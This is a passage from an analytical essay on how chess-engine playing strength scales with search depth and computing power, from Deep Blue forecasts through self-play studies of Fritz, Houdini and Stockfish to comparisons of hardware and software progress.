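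The rule is much more accurate when judged by depth. If 14 or 15 plies correspond to 3400, then 12 plies correspond to about 2900 on the USCF scale, or 2825 on the FIDE scale, which gives an expected score of 3.2. The actual score of 2 is only one standard deviation lower. For 1997, a depth of 13 plies gives an expected score of 4.7 against an actual 3.5, and chance could easily produce that difference too. The conversion from speed to depth was therefore probably less reliable than the conversion from depth to rating, because of the losses in parallel search.

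John Stanback had proposed a curve with shrinking gains in the discussion that Uski started. He supposed that a program rated 2200 at 1,000 positions a second would gain 70 points from the first doubling of speed and about 10 per cent less from each doubling after that than from the one before. Under this rule, no amount of speed could lift the program above 2900. To allow for the inefficiency of parallel search, he treated Deep Blue's 250 million positions a second as equivalent to 64 million and arrived at 2763. A constant 77 points per doubling would have given more than 3400 from the same start. Deep Blue's combined score of 5½ out of 12 against Kasparov corresponds to about 2770, close to Stanback's figure. But he had guessed the starting rating, the first gain, the rate of decline and the allowance for parallel search, so the agreement does little to confirm his curve.

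### Moravec's chart

The best-known chart of this history is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, and appears in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Regan cites it and describes its points as nearly a straight line up to Deep Thought II, the intermediate machine, at 11 plies and close to 2700. Deep Blue, at 13 plies and 2700 to 2750, falls well below the line. Extending the line from Deep Thought II at 200 points per ply would put a 13-ply machine at 3100 and a 14- or 15-ply machine at about 3400. Deep Blue's rating therefore seems to refute a forecast that the earlier points seem to justify.

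The apparent bend depends on a single point with a doubtful rating. Deep Blue's result in 1997 suggests about 2860 instead of 2700 to 2750, which would reduce the shortfall from roughly 370 points to 240. Two standard errors for a six-game match are nearly 290 points either way, so the straight line would still lie within the uncertainty.

In a chart caption in *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) notes that chess machines reached the world champion's level when their specialised processing power was about 3 per cent of his estimate for a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 3 per cent, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency independently, so machines could have reached the champion's level at almost any processing power and still been consistent with his estimate.

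### Rating the moves instead of the results

Regan's intrinsic performance rating, already mentioned for Belle, gets more information from the few games available than a rating based on results would, because each game provides dozens of moves but only one result. The chess program Rybka 3 first evaluates essentially every legal move in each position to a nominal depth of 13 plies. Regan then compares the player's moves with these evaluations. A statistical model, fitted to thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700, converts the pattern of choices and errors into the rating of a human who would typically play that way.

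The calculation leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side is ahead by more than three pawns. It also adjusts for players making larger errors when one side already has a clear advantage. The ranges below are two standard errors either way.

| Machine and opponent | Machine's score | Machine's intrinsic rating | Opponent's intrinsic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
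| Deep Thought, Long Beach, 1988 | 5.5 / 7 | 2780 ± 230 | 2400 ± 265 |
| Hitech, Arnold Denker, 1989 | 3.5 / 4 | 3085 ± 275 | 2100 ± 555 |
| Deep Thought, Kasparov, 1989 | 0 / 2 | 2265 ± 815 | 2445 ± 340 |
| Deep Blue, Kasparov, 1996 | 2 / 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue, Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5 / 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

The ranges remain wide. Hitech's 3085 comes from only 97 moves against a grandmaster who played badly, and it is more than 600 points above Hitech's USCF rating at about that time. The range for Deep Blue in 1997 is 2660 to 3040, which includes both Moravec's estimate and a level well above any human's.

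The ratings also conflict with the results. In 1996 Deep Blue's intrinsic rating was 305 points higher than Kasparov's, which predicts a score of about five points out of six, yet Kasparov won the match comfortably. Regan's caveats may explain the conflict. His method measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent, and it actually measures similarity to Rybka 3. A computer may play more like another computer than an equally strong human does. According to Tan, Kasparov changed his strategy after losing the first game, and steering the game towards positions that a machine handles badly would not necessarily make his own moves look more accurate.

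Regan warns that the method is less able to distinguish between players above 3000. The model is based on games by humans rated up to 2700, so higher values are extrapolations, and a player who is better than Rybka 3 at that depth may be penalized for choosing different moves. Intrinsic ratings can support the view that Deep Blue played at about the world champion's level, but they could not distinguish a machine rated 3100 from one rated 3400.

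### What each forecast got right

Berliner's team was right that projections tended to overestimate the gain. Deep Blue needed to search at least 100 million positions a second to compete with Kasparov, about ten times what a simple extrapolation from Hitech or Deep Thought would suggest. If the team's statement meant that a machine relying mainly on search would not reach the top in the foreseeable future, it proved wrong within eight years.

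Read literally, though, Berliner's forecast concerned a program whose knowledge did not improve, and Deep Blue's did. Hsu's team was already improving the evaluation function in 1990, and Moravec credits better scoring of positions as well as the enormous growth in search. A fair test would have run Deep Thought's old evaluation function on Deep Blue's hardware against Kasparov. Berliner had also spoken of small increases in depth, whereas Hsu proposed an increase of four plies, so the two forecasts contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

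Hsu's team correctly predicted that special hardware and deep search would bring a machine to championship level, but its date of 1992 was five years too early. The machine that beat Kasparov searched about 13 plies, instead of the 14 or 15 in the forecast. The team had also planned for a billion positions a second, ten times the speed of the 1996 version.

Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections, which is a fair description of its strength. He also compares Hsu's forecast of 3400 with ratings from the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs, where no entrant was rated above 3230 when he wrote. This second comparison cannot settle whether the forecast was right, because Hsu extended a USCF scale whose level came from games among humans, while an engine list has its own anchor and, as Regan himself notes, games between computers do not connect to the human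 rating system. The forecast can be tested only relative to Kasparov. It implies that a machine searching a billion positions a second would be rated 500 points above him and score about 95 points in 100 games against him, but IBM never played that match.

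## Fritz, Houdini and Stockfish: the shrinking gain from doubling compute

Deep Blue played Kasparov only twelve times, but a program on a home computer can play that many games against itself in an afternoon. By the late 1990s, a researcher with a few PCs could collect the thousands of games needed to plot playing strength against computing power.

Almost everyone expected diminishing returns from deeper search, but no self-play experiment had yet demonstrated them in chess. Heinz lists the studies that followed Belle's. In 1988 Szabo and Szabo had their program TechMate play 6,882 games on two Atari ST computers and measured a gain of 156 points per doubling of thinking time. The gain declined slightly at long times, where they had the fewest games. In 1994 Mysliwietz found 109 points per doubling for the parallel program Zugzwang and no decline over nine doublings, but with 50 games per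 match, each step has a standard error of up to 50 points. In a 1997 study of the program The Turk, with 80 games per match, the deeper side's score even rose from six plies onwards.

### Fritz 6 at depths 5 to 12

Heinz chose Fritz 6, a commercial program, so that others could repeat his work. In each match, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. Depth means the nominal depth of the last search round, with the program's usual pruning and extensions left on. Each copy had 32 megabytes of memory for positions already searched. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours between games. Heinz switched off learning and the endgame databases.

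Heinz's MIT memorandum of May 2000 covers 17,150 games, including a calibration match of 2,500 games between two copies of the same program, each searching 8 plies deep, in which White scored 51.4 per cent. For the version he published in 2001, Heinz extended all eight matches to 3,000 games each, or 24,000 in total. Haworth's *Self-Play* (2003) reprints the 2001 results.

| Step in depth | Games, memorandum | Gain, memorandum | Gain, 2001 version |
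|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 3,000 | 159 | 159 |
| 6 to 7 | 3,000 | 169 | 169 |
| 7 to 8 | 3,000 | 137 | 137 |
| 8 to 9 | 2,500 | 118 | 134 |
| 9 to 10 | 1,050 | 112 | 115 |
| 10 to 11 | 1,050 | 101 | 92 |
| 11 to 12 | 1,050 | 84 | 84 |

The gain per ply halves between depth 7 and depth 12. In the 2001 version, the deeper side's share of wins fell from 56 to 35 per cent and draws rose from about 31 to 53 per cent, while its losses stayed near 11 per cent.

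The result for the step from 8 to 9 plies is less reliable than the others. If Heinz added 500 games to the 2,500 in the memorandum, the deeper side must have scored 78 per cent in the new games, compared with 66 per cent in the old ones. Chance cannot explain such a jump. He may instead have replayed the match or replaced some of the games.

Heinz claimed 95 per cent confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8. For each match he calculated a 95 per cent range for the winner's scoring rate minus the loser's. In the memorandum, the ranges for the four deepest steps all end at or below 0.369, and those for the first two steps begin at 0.397 or above, so the gain cannot have been constant throughout. But the range for the step from 7 to 8 plies starts at 0.342 and overlaps with the deeper ones, so his figures support the claim only for the first two steps. Heinz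 also conceded that the gain could have been constant up to 8 plies and then constant again at a lower value, though he thought this very unlikely.

Haworth showed that the evidence was stronger than Heinz had realised. Requiring two ranges not to overlap is too strict a test. When two matches are independent, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their variances, so a smaller gap between the scores is enough. Heinz had also treated every game as a win or a loss, which overstated the variance. If s is the expected score and d the share of draws, the variance of one game is s(1 − s) − d/4. At depth 12, more than half the games were draws, which cut the variance by more than half.

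The deeper side's score fell from 65.9 per cent at depth 10 to 61.8 per cent at depth 12. With the variances added, this fall is 3.3 standard errors, and counting draws as draws raises it to 4.9. Haworth concluded with more than 99.9 per cent confidence that the score declined through depths 6, 8, 10 and 12 and through depths 7, 9 and 11. Confidence is only 68 per cent, however, that the gain was smaller for the step to depth 9 than for the step to depth 8, and the gain probably rose between the first two steps.

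As with Belle, a falling branching factor could explain a shrinking gain per ply. To halve the gain, the branching factor would have to fall to its square root within five plies, for example from 4 to 2. That is a large change for one program, but ruling it out would require node counts or search times.

### Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8, doubling by doubling

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos played two copies of the program Houdini 3 against each other with a fixed number of nodes per move, giving one copy twice as many as the other. He then repeatedly doubled both limits and ran a new match. The six matches with the lowest limits had about 5,000 games each, the next three about 2,000 and the last three about 1,000. The final match took a day and a half. The standard error, calculated from his counts of wins, draws and losses, is 4 to 7 points per match.

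Michael Hippke built a similar ladder for Stockfish 8 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, mainly to compare programs and hardware from different years. He started from 17.5 million nodes per move, where the CCRL rating list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302, and halved the thinking time twelve times. His steps begin at node counts about 7 to 9 per cent higher than those in the table.

| Nodes per move | Gain, Houdini 3 | Gain, Stockfish 8 |
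|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | – |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 to 16 million | – | 14 |

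Houdini's gain falls at every step, while Stockfish's falls overall but fluctuates. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 in the lower half, which should keep the standard error below about 15 points, yet neighbouring gains there differ by as much as 191 points. The cause may be the way the programs keep time. His computer searched about 7.8 million nodes a second, so 34,000 nodes take about four milliseconds and 4,300 take half a millisecond. Chess programs usually keep time in whole milliseconds, so at such speeds a copy given half the time may not search half as many nodes.

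The 14-point gain at the top step is a poor estimate for a different reason. It comes from 100 games, so its standard error is about 15 points even if four in five games were drawn. Hippke's sample command also doesn't specify a set of openings. If he ran the matches that way, every game began from the normal starting position, which encourages draws and repeated games.

Other tests of Stockfish at high speeds found larger gains from doubling. The web page *Experiments* reports matches between two copies of Stockfish 9, one with twice the other's time. Doubling was worth 109 points when the slower copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points at one minute and 45 points at 20 minutes. The last figure also comes from 100 games and has a standard error of about 20 points. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, measured a gain of 28 points from 51 to 102 million nodes,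 with 11 wins, 3 losses and 86 draws. That gain is larger than Hippke's, at several times as many nodes, but the uncertainties are large enough that both could be right.

Blass was more interested in the bottom of the curve, where the gain from each doubling grows with compute. Doubling from 100 to 200 nodes added only 40 points, while doubling from 3,125 to 6,250 and again to 12,500 added 286 each time. Each of these low steps was measured over 4,000 to 8,000 games, so chance doesn't explain the rise.

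*Experiments* found the same pattern by depth. Stockfish 9 gained 23 points from its second ply and 254 from its ninth, after which the gain shrank. The older program ProDeo gained 429 points from its second ply and generally less from each later one. When ProDeo and Stockfish 8 searched to equal depth, ProDeo scored 92 per cent at four plies and only 30 per cent at twelve. Stockfish discards so many moves that its shallow searches are poor, and this pruning helps only when it searches deeper. Haworth had asked whether extra plies bring increasing benefits at first, and they do for Stockfish but not for ProDeo.

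A self-play ladder also needs an anchor on the human scale. Diogo Ferreira used the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which selected the world champion's challenger, to tie the search depth of an earlier version, Houdini 1.5a, to human ratings. Such an anchor can set the ladder's level at one point, but it cannot correct the rating gaps between steps if self-play exaggerates them.

### Straight line, bend or limit

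Houdini's rating curve clearly flattens when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The first doubling of nodes added 225 points more than the last, a difference of about 26 standard errors. Short stretches of the curve can still look straight because consecutive doublings sometimes add nearly the same amount. The two doublings between 128,000 and 512,000 nodes added 136 and 134 points, and the last two added 79 and 78.

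It is much harder to say whether the curve approaches a limit within reach. Laskos fitted the gain with the expression a/(bx^c + 1), where x is the number of doublings, and added up all the gains still to come. He concluded that a perfect program would be rated about 4,870 on CCRL, some 1,700 points above Houdini 3 at 40 moves in 40 minutes. He also offered a rule of thumb:

gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

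where N is the number of nodes per move. It fits best if N is the smaller of the two allowances. With this rule, another forum member added up 50 million further doublings and reached only 4,540 to 4,590.

A simpler curve, in which the gain starts at 307 points and shrinks by 12 per cent with each doubling, fits just as well but gives a very different limit. It matches all twelve of Laskos's measurements to within about 10 points. In the argument over Deep Blue, John Stanback had guessed a decline of about 10 per cent. With the 12 per cent decline, the doublings beyond Houdini's level on CCRL add only another 320 to 370 points, which puts the limit near 3,500. The three estimates of the limit differ by up to 1,400 points, although all come from the same twelve matches.

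A curve can flatten and still rise without limit, as it does if the gain per doubling shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of doublings. The best-fitting curve of this type misses several of Houdini's steps by 20 points or more, which is three to four standard errors. When a curve of this type is fitted to the last six steps alone, chance could just about explain the misses. Over the whole range, the measurements favour a decline fast enough to imply a limit, but they do not establish where that limit is.

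In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm ran self-play matches of 3,000 games with Komodo 9.3. A forum member fitted the results with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a fixed height. Laskos, writing in the same source, took the fit to mean that Komodo would stop gaining from extra time at a CCRL rating of 3,700 to 3,800, where every self-play game would end in a draw. This limit is more than 1,000 points below his estimate from Houdini.

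Draws partly explain the bend in all these curves. Adam Hair reported in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain for the program Gaviota shrank much less when draws were left out.

### When the opponent is another program

Self-play can exaggerate the gain from compute. Two copies of one program evaluate positions in the same way, so when one searches deeper, most of the difference between them comes from search. A different program may steer the game into positions that both copies evaluate wrongly, where extra depth helps less.

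Osterlund's *Elo versus speed* provides data for a test. He entered Stockfish, Crafty and his own program Texel in one tournament, each in three versions that had 6, 12 or 24 seconds for 60 moves. Every version played every other version 416 times, for a total of 14,976 games. The last column of the table averages the gains he measured against the six versions of the other two programs.

| Program and time | Gain against its own copy | Gain against other programs |
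|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 6 to 12 seconds | 178 | 171 |
| Stockfish, 12 to 24 seconds | 134 | 146 |
| Crafty, 6 to 12 seconds | 174 | 123 |
| Crafty, 12 to 24 seconds | 114 | 108 |
| Texel, 6 to 12 seconds | 196 | 153 |
| Texel, 12 to 24 seconds | 162 | 142 |

Doubling the time added an average of 160 points in self-play and 140 against other programs, so self-play exaggerated the gain by about 14 per cent. Osterlund puts the margin of error for a single match at about 30 points, and one of the six rows shows a smaller gain in self-play. The average is some evidence of exaggeration, but three programs at very fast speeds are a small sample.

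The effect can be much larger when a programmer changes the search itself. Diep's programmer told Osterlund that one kind of pruning let the program search two plies deeper and beat the unpruned version, but that the unpruned version was clearly stronger against other opponents, by roughly 20 per cent of the points. He also recalled that at the 2011 world championship the program Jonny ran on more than 800 processor cores and reached 40 plies, yet castled on the wrong side and lost. He thought the mistake came from Jonny's evaluation and that the deep search did not correct it. These are one programmer's recollections, and he gave no game counts.

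Adding up the rating gains from successive doublings may overstate the total gain, even in self-play. *Experiments* also matched copies of Stockfish 9 whose thinking times differed by a factor of eight. Starting from 15 seconds for 40 moves, the gains from three separate doublings add up to 286 points, but the copy with more time scored 81.8 per cent in the direct match, which corresponds to only 261 points. Starting from 30 seconds, the sum is 243 and the direct result is 217. Each gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and the two gaps are not fully independent because they share some matches. If the pattern is real, the totals for Houdini and Stockfish 8, which each span twelve doublings, are too high by an unknown amount.

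The gain from doubling still shrank against other programs. In Osterlund's tournament, it fell from an average of 149 points for the first doubling to 132 for the second. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, replied that the gain drops sharply with each doubling. His rule of thumb was that each 1 per cent increase in speed adds two rating points in games faster than bullet chess and one point in games of about five minutes a side. About 70 successive increases of 1 per cent double the speed, so these rates correspond to about 140 and 70 points per doubling.

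### The gain for current versions of Stockfish

The developers of Stockfish measure the gains from much smaller speed increases, because most of their improvements are small. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces their data for two time controls. At 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, running 16 per cent faster gains the program 32.4 points and running 8 per cent faster gains it 13.7, each with an error of about 3 points. At 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, the gains are 20.9 and 12.2 points, each with an error of 2.6.

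A 16 per cent increase in speed is log2 1.16, or 0.21 doublings. Fitting a constant rate to all the measured speed-ups gives about 146 points per doubling at the shorter time control and 99 at the longer one, with errors of 12 and 10 points. A full doubling would be worth slightly less, because the gain shrinks as speed increases. The longer control allows six times as much time, or 2.6 doublings, so the gain falls by about 14 per cent per doubling. This is close to the 12 per cent for Houdini, although the programs and methods have little in common. The 99 points also roughly agree with the 83 that *Experiments* found for Stockfish 9 at 40 moves in one minute, where the time per move is similar.

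These test data are at least three years old, and newer versions probably gain less. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish at short, long and very long time controls. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is rated 3553, 3627 and 3665, while Stockfish 9, from 2018, is rated 3083, 3289 and 3397. Each time control may have its own anchor, so the difference between 3553 and 3627 is not a reliable measure of what Stockfish 18 gained from the extra time. The gap between the two versions at the same time control does not depend on the anchor, and it shrinks from 470 points to 338 and then to 268 as the time control lengthens.

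Stockfish 9 therefore gained about 200 points more than Stockfish 18 when the time control went from short to very long. The figure of 99 points per doubling at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move is best treated as an upper estimate for the current program.

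## Old and new chess programs on equal hardware

Self-play ladders like those for Houdini and Stockfish show how extra computing power affects an unchanged program. Historically, programs changed while computers became faster, so the rise in top ratings has two causes. Chess programmers argued for years about how much each contributed. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, one programmer recalls Robert Hyatt crediting hardware at a tournament in 2008. The programmer disagreed, and gave alpha-beta pruning as his first example of what software had contributed.

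Since many old programs still run, experiments can test such claims. A researcher can run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one. The two tests can give very different answers, as these invented ratings show:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2700 |
| New program | 2700 | 3500 |

The total rise is 1,100 points. If the old program moves to the new computer first, hardware adds 300 points and the new program then adds 800, so hardware accounts for 27 per cent. If the new program replaces the old one first, software adds 300 points and the new computer then adds 800, so hardware accounts for 73 per cent. Both calculations are valid. They differ because each program suits the computers of its day, and 500 of the points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer. The measurements don't show how to divide those 500 points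 between hardware and software, so splitting them equally is a convention.

### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports a test of a new program at old speeds. A hardware overhang exists when computers are fast enough for some level of performance but the programs to reach it don't yet exist. Hippke played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8 and slower versions of itself, with several older programs for calibration. He simulated old computers by limiting the number of nodes Stockfish could search. He then used published benchmarks to convert each limit into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when a processor of that speed came out. He estimated that the error in computing power was about 20 per cent, and certainly below 50 per cent, and that the year could be off by up to two years.

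Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 on 2019 hardware, at roughly 100,000 MIPS, and its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486-DX4 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary personal computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Stockfish lost 550 points over 10.5 halvings of computing power, an average of 52 points per halving.

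Hippke put the maximum overhang at slightly more than ten years. This fits the baseline in his second study, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the yearly leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. By 2005, 11 years after the 486, a program on a personal computer had passed human level on that list, which Shredder 9 then led on a 1.2 GHz Athlon.

His later data allow a check. He found a benchmark of 6,200 nodes a second for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, or 1.1 million nodes in a three-minute move. His ladder for Stockfish 8 implies a rating of about 3200 on that machine. Part of that ladder looked doubtful. But even if Stockfish lost as many points per halving as Houdini did, its rating would be about 2980, still above Kasparov's. For a 386 from 1989, at 1,000 nodes a second, the Stockfish ladder gives about 3000 and the Houdini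 ladder about 2650, so the answer depends on which ladder is right.

Hippke also assumed that Kasparov's rating of 2850, which came from games against people, is on the same scale as Stockfish's, which came from games against programs. If each halving of computing power lowers Stockfish's rating by 52 points, an error of 100 points changes the computing power needed to match Kasparov by a factor of almost four. Hippke kept the memory constant at every speed. Stockfish's usual allowance of 128 megabytes was possible but uncommon on a 486-era machine, although he later estimated that the size of the table of searched positions changes the rating by only a few points.

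On old hardware, programs built on neural networks do worse than conventional ones. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a large network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need half as much computing power to reach the same level. The larger networks might not run on such machines.

### Christiano's question

A full comparison tests new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, offered up to $10,000 for both tests. He wanted to separate the effects of better software and bigger computers from a third factor, software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

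He proposed measuring software progress in computing power instead of rating points. The tester first runs the old program on its own hardware and finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. The tester then runs the new program on its own hardware and finds how much computing the old program needs to compete. In his example, the new program needs only 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software progress is then equivalent to a 100-fold increase in computing power at the old level of play and a 10,000-fold increase at the new one. The difference arises because the new program is adapted to bigger computers.

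Christiano suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship with a 2021 version of Stockfish. He asked testers to use the same amount of memory as the old machine and to remove opening books and endgame tables, which large computers had helped to produce. He also wanted a third program as a check, because a match between only two programs can give misleading results.

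Gwern Branwen pointed Christiano to Hippke's work from the year before, and Christiano said he would probably pay Hippke $1,000 for it. Hippke joined the discussion and predicted that software would account for about 70 per cent of the progress over 25 years, after first reversing the shares of software and hardware. He compared the 700 points that Stockfish had gained in eight years at constant computing power with 375 points from hardware that had become 400 times faster, at 70 points per doubling. But a factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, or 605 points, and 375 points correspond to a factor of only 41. He later compared good home processors from 2013 and 2021 and found a factor of 8, or 210 points. The same method attributes 46, 35 or 23 per cent of the progress to hardware, depending on whether the factor is 400, 41 or 8.

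### Two old programs on modern hardware

Hippke then ran matches between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. He found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to draw level, with a range of 30 to 35. With the eightfold increase that hardware had provided, Stockfish 3 made up 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list, which includes many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests of one version against another. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

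That range is too high. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure only what software added, and the total rise is the software gap plus the 189 points gained from hardware. Hardware's share is therefore 33 per cent with the 379-point gap and 23 per cent with the 631-point gap. Measured in computing power, hardware contributed three doublings and software five, so hardware's share is 38 per cent. From his results, a fair estimate of hardware's share is between a quarter and two fifths.

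The measurements are also hard to reconcile. If three doublings gained 189 points and five closed a gap of 379, the first three doublings were worth 63 points each and the last two 95 each, but in every long ladder the gain per doubling shrinks at such speeds. Hippke recommended at least 100 games per test, which leaves an error of up to 35 points for an even match. He tested only blitz games of 30 seconds or less, and strongly assumed, but did not check, that the results would hold for longer games.

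He also ran the reverse test, in which Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while searching 375,000 nodes per move against 10 million, a factor of 27. This is close to the factor of 32 from the other direction, so there is no sign that the newer version was specially adapted to faster machines. But this test had only ten games, and its result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

To cover a longer interval, Hippke chose Rebel 6.0 instead of Fritz, which did not support the standard interface for automated matches until 2001. Stockfish 13 won all of the first 1,000 games, so he could not calculate a finite rating difference. He then ran 1,911 games on a rented server, at about a minute and a half per side for 40 moves. Rebel drew 18 and won none, and he calculated a difference of 941 points, with an error of 63. Subtracting this from Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3630 gave Rebel a rating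 of 2689 on modern hardware. The Swedish list had rated it 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hardware therefore contributed 274 points, or 23 per cent, of the total rise of 1,215, and software contributed the other 77 per cent.

The 941 points come from a direct match, but the 274 points come from subtracting a rating on the Swedish list from one on CCRL, which has a different pool and a different anchor. If CCRL ratings are 100 points too low compared with Swedish ones, faster hardware added 374 points, or 28 per cent of the total. If they are 100 points too high, it added 174, or 16 per cent. The 274 points amount to only 36 per doubling of computing power, and Hippke himself asked whether they were too few for 200 times as much computing.

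Hippke also reduced Stockfish 13's time per move until it played level with Rebel on modern hardware, which happened at about one eight-hundredth of Rebel's time. Christiano concluded from Hippke's graphs that Stockfish 8 would have needed about one fiftieth of the winner's computation to play at the level of the 1995 championship. The comparison is rough because the programs differ, but it fits Christiano's expectation that better software helps more on faster computers.

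### A smartphone against a desktop computer

*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reports a match between a new chess program on slow hardware and an older one on fast hardware. Silver had heard two strong players claim that chess programs owed all their progress over the previous ten years to faster computers. He ran Komodo 8 on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer with a quad-core i7 processor. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search the starting position to 20 plies. Silver chose the 2006 version of Shredder over the 2004 one because the earlier version could use only one processor core.

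The programs played three openings, each program taking each opening once as White and once as Black, at 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds per move. Silver stopped at six games because he was entering the moves by hand. Komodo won four and drew two, for a score of 5 to 1.

A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 280 points, with a standard error of about 120 after allowing for the draws. If the two sides had been equally strong, Komodo would still have won all four decisive games one time in 16. The result is therefore moderate evidence that eight years of software progress added more strength than a 50-fold increase in speed. The CCRL ratings make this plausible, since Komodo was rated about 460 points above Deep Shredder on a single core. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so Shredder would have had to gain 82 points from each doubling to catch up.

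One reader objected that phones were only eight to ten times slower than desktop computers, but another had measured a factor of 41 with chess programs on his own devices. A more serious objection was that Silver measured the speed ratio with Komodo, and a program from 2006 may not use a modern processor as well as Komodo does, so Shredder's real speed advantage could have been less than a factor of 50. The same objection applies to Rebel on Hippke's server.

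According to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*, Socrates II won the 1993 championship of the Association for Computing Machinery on a 50 MHz 486 and beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a far more powerful machine.

### Estimates from the historical record

Researchers who cannot rerun old programs have to estimate from published ratings how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. She judged that hardware could account for roughly half of this gain, but called the estimates very noisy.

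David Levy and Newborn supported the rule of 200 points per ply by noting that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for every ply that faster hardware added. Grace objected that this credits the entire gain to hardware and none to 11 years of work on software. She pointed out that on equal hardware Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, so software clearly did make progress.

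She also examined the Swedish association's 2008 change of equipment, which doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and introduced a 64-bit operating system. The average rating rose by 120 points. Grace estimated from CCRL data that each doubling of cores adds 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That leaves only 0 to 30 points for doubling the processor speed, although programmers commonly quoted 60. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on the Swedish list at the same time, so the rise in the top rating reflected both a better program and better hardware.

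Grace found that programs for the board game Go improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. In the middle of the range, six times as much computing added around 260 points, or 100 per doubling, and gains were smaller beyond that. She again attributed about half of the improvement to hardware. Across all six fields, which included factoring and machine learning, gains from software were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She warned that people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others.

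Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a much higher figure for hardware. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of computing power. Ratings before 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the computer world championship. The line, based on 31 observations, rises by 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 16. That is equivalent to 73 points per doubling, close to the 77 that Hsu's team had assumed.

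For Go, they had 104 observations and found that ratings rose 246 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 24. They estimated each program's rating from its opponents' ranks and the handicap stones. Differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 per cent in Go. They attributed the remaining 12 per cent in chess to other causes, such as better algorithms.

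But the 88 per cent measures how closely the points follow the line, not hardware's share of the progress. Software and hardware improved together, so the slope of a line with computing power as its only variable also includes the steady part of software progress. In their data, computing power grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year. Suppose that a tenfold increase adds 121 points, half their estimate, and that better software adds 17 points a year. Hardware would then also add 17 points a year, for a total of 34, and the line would have the same slope and fit just as well.

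Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to experiments in each field. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a calculation for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Chess programmers have done the same with thinking time. Such experiments show that computing power helps, but the slope estimated from historical data can still be too steep. To settle how much of the progress came from computing power, the slope would have to be measured in the experiments themselves.

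They cite the finding that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, but this is hard to reconcile with their line. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, about 32,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium, which is slightly newer than the 486. At 242 points per tenfold increase, Stockfish on the Pentium should play about 1,090 points below Deep Blue. By Hippke's estimates, it would play at least as well. The discrepancy is six times the 180 points by which programs typically differ from the line.

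### How a flattening curve changes the shares

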